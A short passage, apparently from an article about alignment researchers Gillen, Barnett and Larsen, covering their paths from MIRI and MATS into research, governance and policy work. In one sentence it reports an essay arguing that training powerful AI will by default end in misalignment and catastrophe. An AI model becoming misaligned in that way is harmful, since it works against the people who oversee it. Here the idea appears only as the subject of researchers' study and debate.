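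Gillen stayed closest to the original work. He planned to practise on small problems like those the team had met, such as giving a simple agent a goal it can't directly observe, partly to find out whether he was good enough at them to continue. In 2024 he and Barnett published a long essay arguing that, without fundamental advances, training powerful AI will by default end in misalignment and catastrophe. Barnett had wondered in 2023 whether the technical problem was too hard and they should turn to communication and politics, and later co-wrote MIRI's agenda "AI Governance to Avoid Extinction".

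Larsen also moved towards policy. According to MATS, he left MIRI to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization, and now works at the AI Futures Project, where he co-wrote the forecast "AI 2027". He had done MATS twice, with Wentworth and then with Soares, and estimated that he learned more than three times as fast as he would have alone. He said he would otherwise have been studying infra-Bayesianism, because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment were important.
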